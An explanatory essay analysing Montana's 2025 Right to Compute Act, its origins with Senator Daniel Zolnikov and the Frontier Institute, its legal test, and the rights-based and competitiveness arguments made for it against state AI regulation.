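# Daniel Zolnikov's case for computation as a fundamental right

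## Daniel Zolnikov and the Right to Compute Act

Daniel Zolnikov, a Republican state senator from Billings, Montana, sponsored the Right to Compute Act in 2025. The state law treats owning and using computers as a fundamental right, closely related to the rights of property and free expression. No US state had passed such a law before, as MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* reported. Under the Act, a Montana agency or city needs a very strong reason to restrict computing for lawful purposes, and it may restrict no more than that reason requires.

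In this debate, "compute" is a noun meaning computing power and the hardware and software that supply it. The law exists mainly because of artificial intelligence, which runs on compute. Legislators across the country have been writing rules for AI, and Zolnikov thinks many of those rules are too broad and come from people who hear only the bad news about a technology they don't understand. He wanted Montana to take the opposite approach.

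### A privacy legislator

Zolnikov has worked on technology since he entered the Montana House in 2013. Murphy (2025), writing for the University of Montana's legislative news service, describes a "black helicopter award" on the 26-year-old's desk, a joke about privacy bills that some people likened to conspiracy theories. A few months later, Edward Snowden revealed how much data the National Security Agency was collecting on ordinary people, which made that comparison less convincing.

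Zolnikov has two business degrees and has worked as a management consultant, according to Ballotpedia's *Daniel Zolnikov*. Term limits kept him from running for the House again in 2020. He ran instead for the Public Service Commission, which regulates Montana's utilities, and came third in a three-way Republican primary. He won a Senate seat in 2022. Minutes from the Montana Legislature (2026) show him presiding over its interim committee on energy and technology in January 2026. *Billings area legislative race draws two write-in candidates* (Drew, 2026) reported that he faced two write-in candidates when he stood for re-election that November, after paperwork errors kept the Democrat off the ballot.

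Zolnikov calls himself a "liberty-minded Republican", and in 2016 he endorsed the Libertarian Gary Johnson for president. But he sided with most Republicans on 91% of his Montana Senate floor votes in 2025, slightly above the average for his party, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025).

Two Montana laws from 2023 led up to the Right to Compute Act. Zolnikov sponsored the first, a consumer data privacy law, which passed unanimously. The second protects cryptocurrency mining, which means running computers to process a digital currency's transactions in return for new coins. Supporters called it a "right to mine". One provision, Montana Code Annotated's *Digital asset mining ratemaking* (2023), bars the utility regulator from creating a separate rate class for miners with unduly discriminatory prices. Pluribus News' *Montana emerges as tech policy leader* describes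 the 2025 Act as building on the mining law. The mining law protects one use of a computer from hostile rules, and the Act extends that protection to every lawful use.

The bill came from the Frontier Institute, a free-market think tank in Helena. Pluribus News reported that Zolnikov sits on its board. Charity Navigator's *Frontier Institute Inc* gives the institute's founding year as 2020, and InfluenceWatch notes that it does not disclose its donors. In a 2024 report, the institute had already recommended a right to compute as a way to attract data centres, according to American Thinker's *Montana*. State Policy Network's *Right to Compute Explained* credits the Act to the institute's policy director, Tanner Avery, and his team, and names Zolnikov as the sponsor. Think tanks routinely bring bills to friendly legislators, but the Act's origin means that its wording should not be taken as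 Zolnikov's own.

### Strict scrutiny

The Act's central test comes from US constitutional law. American courts can strike down a law that conflicts with a constitution, and they examine some laws much more strictly than others. For most economic regulation, such as a licensing rule for barbers, a judge asks only whether the legislature could have had a sensible reason for it. The challenger has to prove there was no such reason, and usually loses.

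When a law restricts a right that the courts class as fundamental, such as the freedom to voice a political opinion, the burden of proof shifts to the government. It must show that the law serves a compelling interest, meaning one of the highest importance, and is narrowly tailored, meaning that it restricts no more than the purpose requires. Lawyers call this test strict scrutiny, and many laws fail it.

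Suppose a city bans all data centers because of their noise. Under the lenient test, the ban probably stands, since reducing noise is a reasonable goal. Under strict scrutiny, the city has to explain why a decibel limit at the property line would not have been enough. If it can't, the ban is struck down, even though the noise was a real problem.

The choice of test often determines who wins. The James Madison Institute (2025), a free-market think tank that supports the Act, says the law's main effect is that the government must show a regulation is needed, whereas previously the person being regulated had to show it was not.

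### What the Act contains

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) fills about four pages. It opens with recitals, which explain the law but have no force of their own, on economic growth and competition with "adversarial nations". The Act also uses them to acknowledge that technology leaders themselves worry that some uses of powerful computers may endanger public health and safety, and to object that federal and state governments keep proposing "far-reaching restrictions" on computing.

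Article II, section 3 of the Montana constitution protects the right to acquire, possess and protect property, and section 7 protects freedom of expression. The legislature found that these provisions "also embody the notion of a fundamental right" to own and use technological tools, including computational resources. Murphy's summary, that the bill gives AI First Amendment protection, is therefore slightly inaccurate, because the Act rests on the state constitution, not the federal one, and the right belongs to the people who own or use the machine.

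The finding does not bind courts, which make the final decision on what a constitution means, and a legislature cannot amend a constitution by passing an ordinary bill. A Montana judge may treat the finding as good evidence of what lawmakers believed in 2025 and still disagree with it.

The Act's operative rule is that government actions restricting the private ownership or use of computational resources for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". This is recognisably the strict scrutiny test, though the Act never uses that phrase. If anything, it is slightly harder to satisfy, because "demonstrably" requires evidence and the Act's definition of a compelling government interest already excludes anything the government could achieve by less restrictive means. The definition gives four examples of compelling interests,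 including the abatement of nuisances from data centres.

After describing restrictions on computing, the drafters of the rule added an ambiguous clause, "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression". This could be a description, so that every restriction on lawful computing counts as an infringement and has to pass the test. It could also be a condition, so that the test applies only once a challenger has shown that a particular restriction infringes those rights. On the second reading the Act adds little, because a law that infringes a fundamental right would face a demanding test anyway. The finding has no such clause and covers "any restrictions", which favours the broad reading, but it is a statement of intent, and courts apply the rule. The word "citizens'" is a smaller source of ambiguity. The James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational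 Liberty in America* describes the guarantee as covering organisations as well as individuals, but a company is not obviously a citizen.

The definitions are very broad. "Computational resources" are any tools, technologies, systems or infrastructure, "digital, analog, existing, or some other form", that help anyone to compute, or to store, transmit or use data. The listed examples range from hardware and sensors to cryptography and quantum applications. The definition covers data centres and phones and, read literally, slide rules and perhaps filing cabinets. AI appears only as machine learning and gets no special treatment.

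"Government actions" cover any law, ordinance, regulation, rule, policy, condition, test, permit or administrative practice that restricts the "common or intended use" of these resources by the "owner or invitees". The phrase "owner or invitees" may narrow the right more than its supporters suggest. In property law, an invitee is someone who comes onto a property at the owner's invitation. Most people who use AI send requests to a company's servers and own none of the machines it runs on. The text does not settle whether a chatbot's customer is an invitee of the data centre, so the courts would have to decide.

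The phrase "lawful purposes" is the other weak point. Zolnikov summarised the law as "Everything is legal except for what's not", a remark that appeared on the discussion site Tildes in a thread called *Right to compute laws may be coming to your state this year*. A commenter there sarcastically thanked him for guaranteeing every use of AI except the forbidden ones. The circularity is a real problem, because if a legislature can make a use unlawful just by banning it, the right protects only what nobody has banned yet. State Policy Network has a better answer. It says that illegal behaviour stays illegal, and that the right protects people against extra requirements imposed merely because they used software. Fraud committed with a laptop would still be illegal, but a special licence for owning the laptop would have to pass the law's test.

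### Whom it binds

The Act's restrictions apply only to government in Montana, including the state, counties, cities, towns and their subdivisions. An employer may still forbid AI at work, and an AI company may still cut off a customer. A separate section rules out any reading of the Act that would preempt federal law, so the Act would give Montanans no defence if Congress required licences for AI models. Private parties have only one duty under the Act: they must write a risk management policy when AI controls critical infrastructure such as a dam or a refinery.

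The Act also covers state statutes, but an ordinary statute cannot bind a later legislature. If Montana's lawmakers passed a strict AI law in 2027, the newer and more specific law would normally override the Act, unless a court agreed that the constitution itself protects computing. Counties, cities and agencies cannot override the Act, so it constrains them most. New Hampshire has been considering a constitutional amendment, which would bind its legislature too.

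The Act sets no penalties, puts no agency in charge of enforcement and creates no express right to sue. Someone who thinks a rule violates it has to ask a court to set the rule aside. Fairbanks (2026), in *Missoula AI company sues city over data center restrictions*, reported one such case, which CubCloud AI filed against the city of Missoula on 4 November 2026 over a zoning change that blocks data centres within city limits. The company's lawyers come from the Goldwater Institute in Arizona and are working through the Big Sky Legal Project, which is hosted on the Frontier Institute's website. The Frontier Institute, the think tank behind the bill, is therefore also involved in testing it in court.

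A law can also have an effect without a lawsuit, by making officials cautious. Vanderby (2026), in *How Montana's 'Right to Compute Act' stymies data center regulation*, reported that when a developer proposed a 5,000-acre data centre at Broadview, more than 7,000 people signed a petition to make such projects subject to a county vote. Mark Morse, who chairs the Yellowstone County Commission, told Vanderby, "We don't know what we have the power to do." His confusion is reasonable, given definitions this wide and no court ruling to guide him.

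### How it passed

LegiScan's *MT SB212* (2025) records that the Senate Energy, Technology and Federal Relations Committee held a hearing on the bill, SB 212, on 30 January 2025, then amended it and approved it 13-0. The full Senate passed it 50-0 on 1 March. The House Business and Labor Committee held its hearing on 13 March and approved the bill 20-0 on 21 March.

Most Democrats then turned against the bill. On 28 March the House passed it 61-38 on third reading, the final vote. All 58 Republicans and three Democrats voted in favour, and 38 Democrats voted against (Olness and Dietrich, 2025, *Senate Bill 212*). Gianforte signed the bill on 16 April, and it took effect immediately.

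All eight Democrats on the House committee voted yes on 21 March. Six days later, at second reading, only three of the 42 Democrats in the chamber did, so at least five of the eight had changed sides. The text had not changed in between, since a House amendment would have required another Senate vote and LegiScan shows none. Personal hostility is also an unlikely explanation, because the House Democrats' leader, Katie Sullivan, belonged to the same informal privacy caucus as Zolnikov and had worked with him on privacy bills. The votes are consistent with a party decision or with late worries about data centres or AI rules. No opponent's published explanation has come to light, and the vote count alone does not establish the reason.

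The American Legislative Exchange Council, which writes model bills for state legislators nationwide, has adopted one that is essentially identical to Montana's Right to Compute Act, according to R Street Institute's *‘Right-to-Compute’ Laws May Be Coming to Your State This Year*.

### What Zolnikov has put on record

No minutes or transcript of either committee hearing on SB 212 has surfaced, so the written record lacks what Zolnikov told the committees. The legislature's committee minutes are only outlines. According to a notice on one set (Montana Legislature, 2023), they list the participants and official actions, and the rest is in an audio recording. Any account of his views has to rest on interviews and press statements, most of which include only a few sentences on the right to compute.

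During the session he told Murphy that the right is "basically the right to use technology", and grouped computers with vehicles and the printing press. After the signing he complained to Pluribus News about "a lot of very bad AI legislation" elsewhere. The longest quotations are in a friendly American Thinker interview from June 2025. Most of what he says there about property concerns personal data, and he leaves readers to extend the point to computers. The article also repeats a description of the Act as a "digital Second Amendment" that protects work on 3D-printed gun parts, but does not attribute it to Zolnikov.

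*Montana Leads the Nation with Groundbreaking Right to Compute Act*, published by westernmt.news, quotes Zolnikov's press statement on the signing that Montana was "protecting freedom and restraining the government". The article also says the law requires a shutdown mechanism and annual reviews for AI in critical infrastructure. The enacted text contains neither, so the article is useful for the quotation but not as a summary of the law.

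Zolnikov's allies have said more about the Act than he has. Kendall Cotton, the founder of the Frontier Institute, made the case for it as a guest on *Lawfare*'s podcast *Scaling Laws* in March 2026 (Frazier and Cotton, 2026). Zolnikov seems less attached to the law than his reputation would suggest. The summary of his Senate work on his website lists DNA, neural data, blockchain, pipelines and single-stairwell apartments, but does not mention the Right to Compute Act.

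## The argument from speech and property rights

Zolnikov has made his rights argument in scattered remarks to reporters. Put together with the text of the Act, it goes roughly like this:

1. People have a right to own and use tools.
2. Computers, including those that run AI, are today's tools, as the printing press once was.
3. The rights of speech and property therefore cover computers.
4. So a government that restricts computing must justify each restriction.

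Zolnikov states the first two premises himself. He told Murphy that the right to compute is "basically the right to use technology" and complained that so many laws single out 21st-century technology when "those are today's tools". He doesn't argue for a general right to tools but seems to assume that everyone accepts it for older ones, so anyone who wants to treat computers differently has to explain why.

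Only part of the third premise comes from Zolnikov. "We're trying to make that a fundamental right," he said in Pluribus News' *Right to compute bills push back on AI regulation*, because "that's what a free-thinking society does". That is a reason to want the right, but it doesn't mention speech or property. The legislature linked the right to both in its findings, and Tanner Avery of the Frontier Institute told Pluribus News that using technology is "an extension of fundamental rights". The requirement that government justify each restriction also comes from the Act.

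Zolnikov talks about *making* computing a fundamental right, whereas the legislature found that the Montana constitution already contains one. Taylor Barkley, policy director of the Abundance Institute, sides with the legislature, writing in the James Madison Institute's journal that the right to compute "doesn't create a new right; it affirms an existing one". If Barkley is correct, Montanans would keep the right even if lawmakers repealed the Act, whereas repeal would end it if Zolnikov's wording is more accurate.

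### Presses, vehicles and guns

Zolnikov compared computers to several older tools, and the printing press supports his argument best. A government can silence a newspaper by restricting its equipment, and American courts have long recognized this. In 1983 the US Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, even though the tax didn't depend on what they printed. Computers now do most of the work that presses used to do, so a ban on owning computers would restrict speech.

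The comparison to vehicles is worse for Zolnikov's case. American governments register cars, license drivers and set crash standards for manufacturers, and hardly anyone thinks this violates a fundamental right. If an AI model is like a car, a safety test before release is normal. Zolnikov would need a reason to think AI is more like the press, and he doesn't give one in his published remarks.

Keith Ammon, the Republican state representative who proposed New Hampshire's constitutional amendment, told Pluribus News that the right is "like the freedom of the press or the Second Amendment". The gun comparison fits in one way, because the Second Amendment protects owning a physical object as well as using it. But that amendment mentions arms, while neither the US nor the Montana constitution mentions a right to own computers, so supporters have to derive it from other rights.

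Zolnikov's phrase "free-thinking society" suggests that the right to compute could also be derived from freedom of thought. The campaign site *Right To Compute* has the slogan "Compute is to thought as the printing press was to speech", and Barkley describes the computer as an amplifier of human cognition, like the abacus. Zolnikov used similar language about a different bill in the same session, on data from brain activity: "You own your ideas, you own your thoughts." This argument works well for someone who uses a model at home to think through a medical problem without publishing anything, but less well for a data centre that handles other people's requests or an AI system that acts with little human direction.

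### A right against government only

Zolnikov argues for a right to use computers without government interference. In his signing statement, published by Western MT News, he objected to governments trying to "gain state control over modern technologies". A "right to compute" could also mean that the state must give everyone access to a computer, or that companies controlling the chips or the models may not turn customers away, but Zolnikov argues for neither. The Act likewise protects people only from government interference, so it doesn't help Montanans who can't afford a computer.

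Zolnikov is willing to restrain companies, as his 2023 privacy law does, but he doesn't treat that as part of this right. Ammon worries about corporate power, and told Pluribus News that three giant companies controlling AI would be "a dystopian future". But his remedy is also to restrain government, because he thinks regulation favours big companies over startups. If he is wrong about that, a right to compute would do nothing to stop three companies from controlling AI.

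### A safety test in a Montana city

Suppose a Montana city passes an ordinance that bans running any AI model above a certain size until the model passes a safety test. A local company with its own servers sues.

The company first has to show that the Montana Act applies, which should be easy because the text covers both city ordinances and tests. The company must also have a lawful purpose. On the narrower reading of the Act, it must also prove that the ordinance infringes its rights to property or expression.

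The burden then shifts to the city, which must name a compelling interest. Preventing a model from helping someone build a biological weapon would surely qualify. The Act's examples don't include this, but the list is open-ended.

The city then needs evidence that the test is "demonstrably necessary". It would have to show that models of this size are dangerous and that the test would reduce the danger. A city would struggle to do this because the company could run the same model from the next county, and residents could still use it over the internet.

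Finally, the city has to show that nothing less restrictive would work, and it would probably lose. The company will suggest alternatives, such as accepting tests the model's developer has already run, or testing only models with dangerous abilities. The size threshold is easy to criticize because it would cover a large weather model but miss a small one trained to design toxins. Barkley makes a similar complaint about President Biden's executive order on AI, calling its computing thresholds "arbitrary".

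Without the Act, the city would probably win unless the company could persuade the judge that the ordinance restricts speech. Under the lenient test, the city would not need any studies. Appleseed AI's *The Right to Compute*, a newsletter essay in favour of the Act, points out that the judge could even supply a reason for the ordinance that the lawmakers never thought of.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a market-oriented think tank, told Pluribus News that a right to compute "essentially reverses the burden of proof on digital innovators", who are "innocent until proven guilty". Thierer had no part in writing the original bill, according to *Right to compute laws may be coming to your state this year*, but he describes its effect in court well. The ordinance separately requires the company to prove that its model is safe before running it, and the Act lifts that requirement only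 if the city loses.

The city is in a weaker position than the comparison with a criminal trial suggests. Prosecutors have search warrants and subpoenas, while the city has much weaker tools before it passes a rule. The company or the model's developer holds most of the evidence about what the model can do. A safety test could provide that evidence, but under the Act the city needs the evidence to justify the test. The city could use findings from universities or national testing bodies, but these would help much less with new models than with well-known ones.

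The presumption of innocence also concerns punishment for something a person has already done. Safety rules for medicines and aircraft instead require the manufacturer to show that the product is safe before anyone uses it. Thierer needs a reason to treat AI differently from these products, which the slogan alone doesn't provide.

### How far speech and property reach

Not every use of a tool for speech is itself speech; a printing press, for example, can print counterfeit banknotes. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court considered a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. It accepted that computer code can be speech, but applied a milder test than strict scrutiny because the law targeted what the program did, regardless of what it expressed. By the same logic, a rule about software that opens a dam's gates would not face strict scrutiny, unlike a rule about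 political opinions in a chatbot's output.

Property rights fill some of the gap, because somebody owns every computer. But they usually get weaker protection in practice. Montana's cities zone land and inspect buildings without having to pass strict scrutiny. The section of the Montana constitution that protects property also guarantees a clean and healthful environment, so a data centre's neighbours could appeal to it too.

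The argument's biggest weakness is that its premises don't justify the Act on its broad reading, which gives strong protection to nearly all uses of a computer. Free speech strongly protects only some uses, and property rights protect nearly all of them but less strongly. A legislature may still decide that the Act's broader protection is good policy.

The disputed clause in the Act's main rule, "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression", could close much of the gap if courts read it as a condition for applying the strict test. The wording in Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025) slightly favours the broad reading. A comma comes before "which", and the singular "infringes" doesn't agree with "actions", as if the drafters meant that restricting computers is itself the infringement. But a judge might hesitate to adopt the broad reading because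 it would require a fire inspection of a server room to pass strict scrutiny.

The phrase "lawful purposes" probably wouldn't let the city in the example escape the Act by declaring it unlawful to run an untested model. The Act expressly covers ordinances, and it would be pointless if any ordinance could exempt itself this way. A judge would more likely ask whether the company's purpose would be lawful without the ordinance.

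The legislature can avoid the Act's requirements more easily, because a later law can override the Act. Lawmakers could declare that their new AI law is narrowly tailored, and a challenger would have to rely on the constitution instead. Appleseed AI therefore overstates the Act's effect when it claims that Montana's legislature must justify restrictions on AI with evidence.

Ammon's amendment would deal with this by changing New Hampshire's constitution. Its text, as printed in Journal of Cyber Policy's *Montana Governor Signs Right to Compute Act into Law*, borrows the Second Amendment's phrase "shall not be infringed", then forbids laws that "unreasonably burden this right". A government can usually pass a reasonableness test more easily than Montana's test. New Hampshire's right would therefore be harder to repeal than Montana's, but perhaps easier to regulate.

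Steve Cobb, who works for an AI startup and gave Ammon the idea for the amendment, sets a different limit, saying "You have the right to do something until you violate somebody else's rights." This improves on Zolnikov's remark that everything is legal except for what's not, because lawmakers can't move Cobb's limit just by passing a ban. But Cobb's limit is hard to apply to AI. If running a model creates a one in a thousand chance of serious harm to strangers, people who disagree about AI regulation will also disagree about whether that violates the strangers' rights.

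### Whom the right protects

Someone could accept the whole argument and still doubt that individuals gain much from the Act. Free speech is valuable partly because it protects people the majority can't stand, such as neo-Nazis, and because they can use it against the government that recognises it. The Act does badly by this standard because the legislature that created the right can override it, and the compelling interests the Act lists, such as stopping fraud, are mostly things voters want to regulate anyway.

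In practice, the Act restrains only agencies, counties and cities. Montana's code places it in a chapter titled "State agency actions affecting private property", and Ohio's version of the bill names only state agencies and local governments. A company that wants to build a data centre is more likely than an individual to have a dispute with a county over computers. On this view, the Act uses the language of individual rights to help the state overrule local government, and companies get most of the benefit.

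Montana's earlier cryptocurrency law fits this account only partly. Montana Code Annotated's *Right to mine digital assets* (2025) stops local governments from keeping mining businesses out of industrial zones, which helps companies. But it also protects people who mine at home, with some exceptions.

Eric Gastfriend, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Pluribus News that the idea is "deeply out of touch" because polls show that the public wants rules for AI. This is a fair point against the Act as policy, but a weak one against the claim that computing is a fundamental right, because if it is, the fact that most people want to restrict it is a reason to protect it.

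The Act's supporters say that it protects ordinary people. Barkley calls it "a defensive mechanism against government overreach" for individuals, and his examples include proposals to make Americans verify their identity before using an app store. Appleseed AI adds that people use AI to write, do research and start small businesses, so a law about who may use it restricts them too. In a March 2026 podcast, Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI law program at the University of Texas, and Kendall Cotton of the Frontier Institute also presented the Act as a way to protect access to AI. Barkley, Frazier and Cotton are not disinterested, since Cotton's institute produced the bill and the other two have positions at the Abundance Institute.

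Bad AI rules can hurt individuals, but many of those rules, including app store laws, come from state legislatures, which the Act restrains least. The objection is stronger on that point than in its claim about companies. Newspapers have won many free speech cases, and those rulings protect everyone. Similarly, a hobbyist with processors in her garage could use the Act against her city just as a company could, if she found a lawyer.

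### The Act in court

No court appears to have applied the Act by early December 2026. Montana judges ruled on two data centre disputes that summer, but on procedural grounds. One refused to let a Broadview resident keep gathering signatures for a ballot measure after the deadline (KPAX, *Judge rules deadline has passed for signatures for Yellowstone County data-center measure*, 2026). The other ruled against the group 406 People First in a signature dispute in Butte (Thompson, *Judge rules against 406 People First in data center ballot initiative lawsuit*, 2026).

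Vanderby wrote that the Act had effectively left the county commissioners unable to act, but the Broadview measure would have faced a legal obstacle even without the Act. Drew (2026), in *Counties take different approaches to data center regulation*, reported that the county attorney's office doubted the measure because of *Treasure County v. Edlund*, in which the Montana Supreme Court rejected a citizens' initiative on wind farms.

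CubCloud AI's lawsuit against Missoula could produce the first ruling. Missoula used to allow a business to run servers if they took up less than half of its building, and CubCloud's took up about 20%, according to MATR's *CubCloud AI Challenges Missoula Data Center Zoning Rules* (2026). In October 2026 the city council adopted a broader definition of a data centre, based on the equipment a business uses instead of its floor area. City staff called the old rule a "loophole", according to Weiss's *Missoula AI company sues city over data center regulations* (2026). The city attorney, Ryan Sudbury, has said Missoula will defend the change.

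Dave Roland of the Goldwater Institute, which represents CubCloud, said in a press statement quoted by Fairbanks that the city considers data centres "the wrong type of business". He argued that if the rule covers a company like CubCloud, it can't be narrowly tailored to noise, light or pollution. That is persuasive if CubCloud's servers cause little noise, light or pollution, which the city may dispute. Missoula can also argue that floor area was a poor measure, since a huge warehouse could be 40% servers and still have passed, but this justifies only a better definition. To justify keeping out everything that meets the definition, the city would have to explain why limits on noise and power use wouldn't be enough.

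The judge may also have to decide whether a company has "citizens'" rights under the Act, and whether CubCloud must prove an infringement before Missoula has to justify anything.

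## The argument from innovation and competitiveness

Zolnikov's other argument is practical, and someone could accept it without believing in a right to compute. "Most states are going in the wrong direction because of fear mongering," he told Pluribus News in early 2025. "All it does is make it unfair to business."

The argument is that broad state laws discourage people from building things with AI, that these laws hurt startups and open-source developers more than big companies, and that the United States needs AI for its economy and security. Zolnikov has made the first point several times and the second briefly. The third comes mostly from his allies and the Act's preamble.

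### Which laws he means

In his quoted remarks, Zolnikov complains about "other states" without naming any. As the bill neared Senate passage, he said Montana should restrict AI "in a narrow, detailed way", unlike states that are "basically trying to ban everything", according to the Daily Montanan's *Lawmakers look to build artificial intelligence framework for Montana*.

His allies are more specific. Avery told Pluribus News that the bill was partly a response to more than 600 AI bills in the states the year before, and Cobb singled out one from California. In November 2025 Montana's interim energy and technology committee, which Zolnikov was chairing two months later, received a slide presentation, the Abundance Institute's *AI* (2025), with lists of state policies to follow and to avoid. Between them, Cobb and the institute object to five measures:

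- California's SB 1047 (2024) would have covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have needed a safety plan, outside audits and a way to shut the model down, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.
- Colorado's AI Act (2024) covers AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. As passed, it told developers and deployers to take reasonable care against discrimination, and deployers also had to assess each system's impact and notify the people affected.
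- New York City's Local Law 144 (2021) makes employers who screen applicants with automated tools get a yearly bias audit, publish the results and tell the applicants.
- California's SB 53 (2025) makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state.
- New York's RAISE Act (2025) puts similar duties on the largest developers.

None of these is close to a ban on AI. SB 1047 came nearest, and it never became law.

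Zolnikov's "most states" is also an exaggeration if he meant laws rather than bills. When he said it, Colorado was the only state that had enacted a comprehensive AI law. A few months later, MultiState reported that the movement for broad AI regulation had won no major victories that year. Counting bills overstates the threat. MultiState was tracking 986 AI bills in 2025, but 48 came from Montana, and many elsewhere dealt with sexual deepfakes or set up study committees. Zolnikov co-sponsored three AI bills by the Democrat Jill Cohenour, including one on health insurers.

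### Whether state laws drive builders away

Regulation certainly costs builders money. A Colorado employer that has to assess its hiring software must pay someone to do it. Zolnikov's argument also requires these costs to be large enough to change how much people build or where they build, and the evidence for that is thin. In their Center for Data Innovation article *How Some States Are Resisting Unnecessary AI Regulations*, Lee and Castro argue that expansive rules would raise compliance costs, slow progress and shrink economic opportunity, but they give no figures. Barkley and Bryce Chinault don't cite a study either in their essay for State Policy Network.

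Colorado provides the best evidence on Zolnikov's side. In August 2025 its legislature postponed the AI Act from February to 30 June 2026 after businesses and local governments complained about the cost, as MeriTalk reported. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, had called a special session partly because of what his office called the law's "impending and costly implementation". So libertarians aren't the only people worried about costs. But these warnings were predictions about a law that hadn't taken effect, and many came from the people who would have to pay.

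Defenders of state regulation often cite California. In a letter to congressional leaders, the California Attorney General's Office (2025) argued that sensible state rules can coexist with innovation, since California regulates technology and is home to 32 of the top 50 AI companies. This is good evidence against the view that all regulation drives AI companies out, but it does little to rebut the claim that regulation does some harm. The companies are in California for the engineers and investors, and the state might have had 35 of the 50 with lighter rules.

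Company addresses are also a bad measure because Colorado's law applies to companies that do business in Colorado, wherever their offices are. A startup that moves from Denver to Billings still has to comply if it keeps its Colorado customers. Montana therefore can't do much to shelter its software companies from other states' laws, and a bad law in Colorado could do a lot of damage even if no company leaves.

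Data centres mostly have to follow the rules of the place where they stand, so if the Montana Act attracts business, data centres should be the first sign of it. The James Madison Institute predicts that states sending a "stable, pro‑innovation signal" will compete better for such projects. The podcast American Potential, introducing an episode with Avery, goes further and describes Montana as already attracting businesses and talent from high-regulation states, again without figures.

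Quantica Infrastructure proposed its Broadview data centre in August 2025, four months after Gianforte signed the Act, according to Vanderby. But the Frontier Institute had called Montana a "world-class" location the year before, citing its cool, dry climate, low risk of natural disasters and fibre-optic cables, as American Thinker reported. A fair test would compare data centre proposals in Montana with those in similar states, such as Wyoming and the Dakotas, before and after April 2025. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether Quantica chose Montana because of the Act or because of these existing advantages.

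### Small firms and open source

Zolnikov told the Daily Montanan that he didn't want Montana "falling in the trap of supporting big tech versus open (source)". Open-source developers publish their AI models so that anyone can download, change and run them. Avery similarly warned Pluribus News that requirements on developers and deployers could squelch startups and open-source models.

The argument about small firms is that many compliance costs are about the same regardless of a company's size. If a bias audit cost $50,000, Google could easily absorb it, but a company with four employees might drop the product. Open-source developers have an additional problem because they can't take back a model once they've published it, while a company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and cut off a customer. A law that holds developers responsible for what others do with their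 models would therefore be hardest on those who publish them.

This is the most convincing part of the practical argument, but it applies to some of the five measures much better than to others. It applies well to Local Law 144, which has no exemption for small employers, and less well to Colorado's law, which excused many businesses with fewer than 50 employees from the paperwork. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do the opposite of what Zolnikov fears, because their main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue rather than on startups.

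Barkley and Chinault accept that SB 1047 was aimed at the largest developers, but they object that it would have set a "permission slip precedent", making it easier for lawmakers to regulate smaller systems later. That could happen, but California took a lighter approach after the veto, and SB 53 dropped the audits and the shutdown requirement. A better objection is that small companies often build on open models released by large ones. If a law leads a company like Meta to stop publishing its models, startups lose out even though the law exempts them.

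### Growth and national security

Zolnikov told Murphy that seeking to ban AI is "not how an innovative nation works". He may have said more in an undated interview on the programme *Montana Talks*, which the radio station KMPT posted online. The station's write-up quotes him directly only on who should pay for data centres' electricity. His views on AI regulation appear only in a summary generated by Otter.AI, a transcription service, and the host asked listeners how well the software had done.

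According to that summary, Zolnikov called for flexible standards and criticized overly strict state laws, comparing them to outdated rules on early cars. He also reportedly argued that AI matters for national security and scientific discovery, and that the country must speed up AI and energy development to stay competitive. Software like this can misattribute statements, so some of these points could be the host's. The write-up's opening line that the nation needs AI for its economy and security is certainly not a quotation from Zolnikov.

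If he did compare AI laws to early car rules, he has a point, since Britain once had a clumsy law requiring a person to walk in front of every self-propelled vehicle. But carmakers later did well under better rules, so the comparison is an argument only against clumsy early rules. That would match the approach he described to the Daily Montanan, of permitting first and restricting narrowly afterwards.

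The security argument is harder to connect to state laws. It was popular in early 2025 because DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had just released a model that could compete with American ones. The leading American companies are mostly in California, and they kept releasing stronger models after SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Publishing a safety plan, as SB 53 requires, doesn't slow a company down much. A strict licensing system might, though nobody knows by how much. If AI is powerful enough to decide a contest between the United States and China, governments also have a reason to care how safely companies build it.

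### The charge of fear mongering

Zolnikov thinks much of the demand for regulation comes from ignorance. According to Sagner's *Montana Lawmakers Move to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, he complained of "a lot of fear of the unknown" when he spoke about the bill in committee, and said that Americans "never used to be like that". He said people used to ask what they could do with a new tool, but now some dislike whatever they don't understand.

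People who understand a technology very well sometimes want the government to regulate it. In the 1920s, the American aviation industry wanted federal safety rules because it doubted that flying could become a real business without them. Congress responded in 1926 with a law to license pilots and certify aircraft.

That had become true of AI by late 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a federal law for the companies building the most advanced models. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, let the government block risky training, and make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a much stronger model could help build its successor. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had backed Amodei's call for a slowdown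 that September.

Zolnikov could call these people self-interested, though he can't dismiss them as ignorant. Axios also reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself. This fits Zolnikov's suspicion of big tech, and a leading company might well like a rule that slows its competitors, although these rules would bind Anthropic too.

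Amodei's proposal doesn't justify most state AI bills. It is a federal plan for a handful of companies, and he opposes a general pause. Colorado's law deals with discrimination by ordinary employers and lenders. Someone could agree with Amodei about the most powerful models and with Zolnikov about Colorado. But fear of AI is no longer good evidence, if it ever was, that a person hasn't looked into it.

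### What the public wants

Gastfriend, who complained that the right to compute is out of touch with public opinion, also told Pluribus News that lawmakers acted too late on social media and shouldn't repeat the mistake. A year later, Brad Carson, the president of Gastfriend's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* (2026) that the state laws the White House calls onerous are "what 80% of the country calls reasonable". Gonzalez, Hester and colleagues, most of them state legislators, cite a poll by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute in which 82% of voters supported a federal agency to regulate AI. The institute favours regulation, but that probably doesn't fully explain such a large majority.

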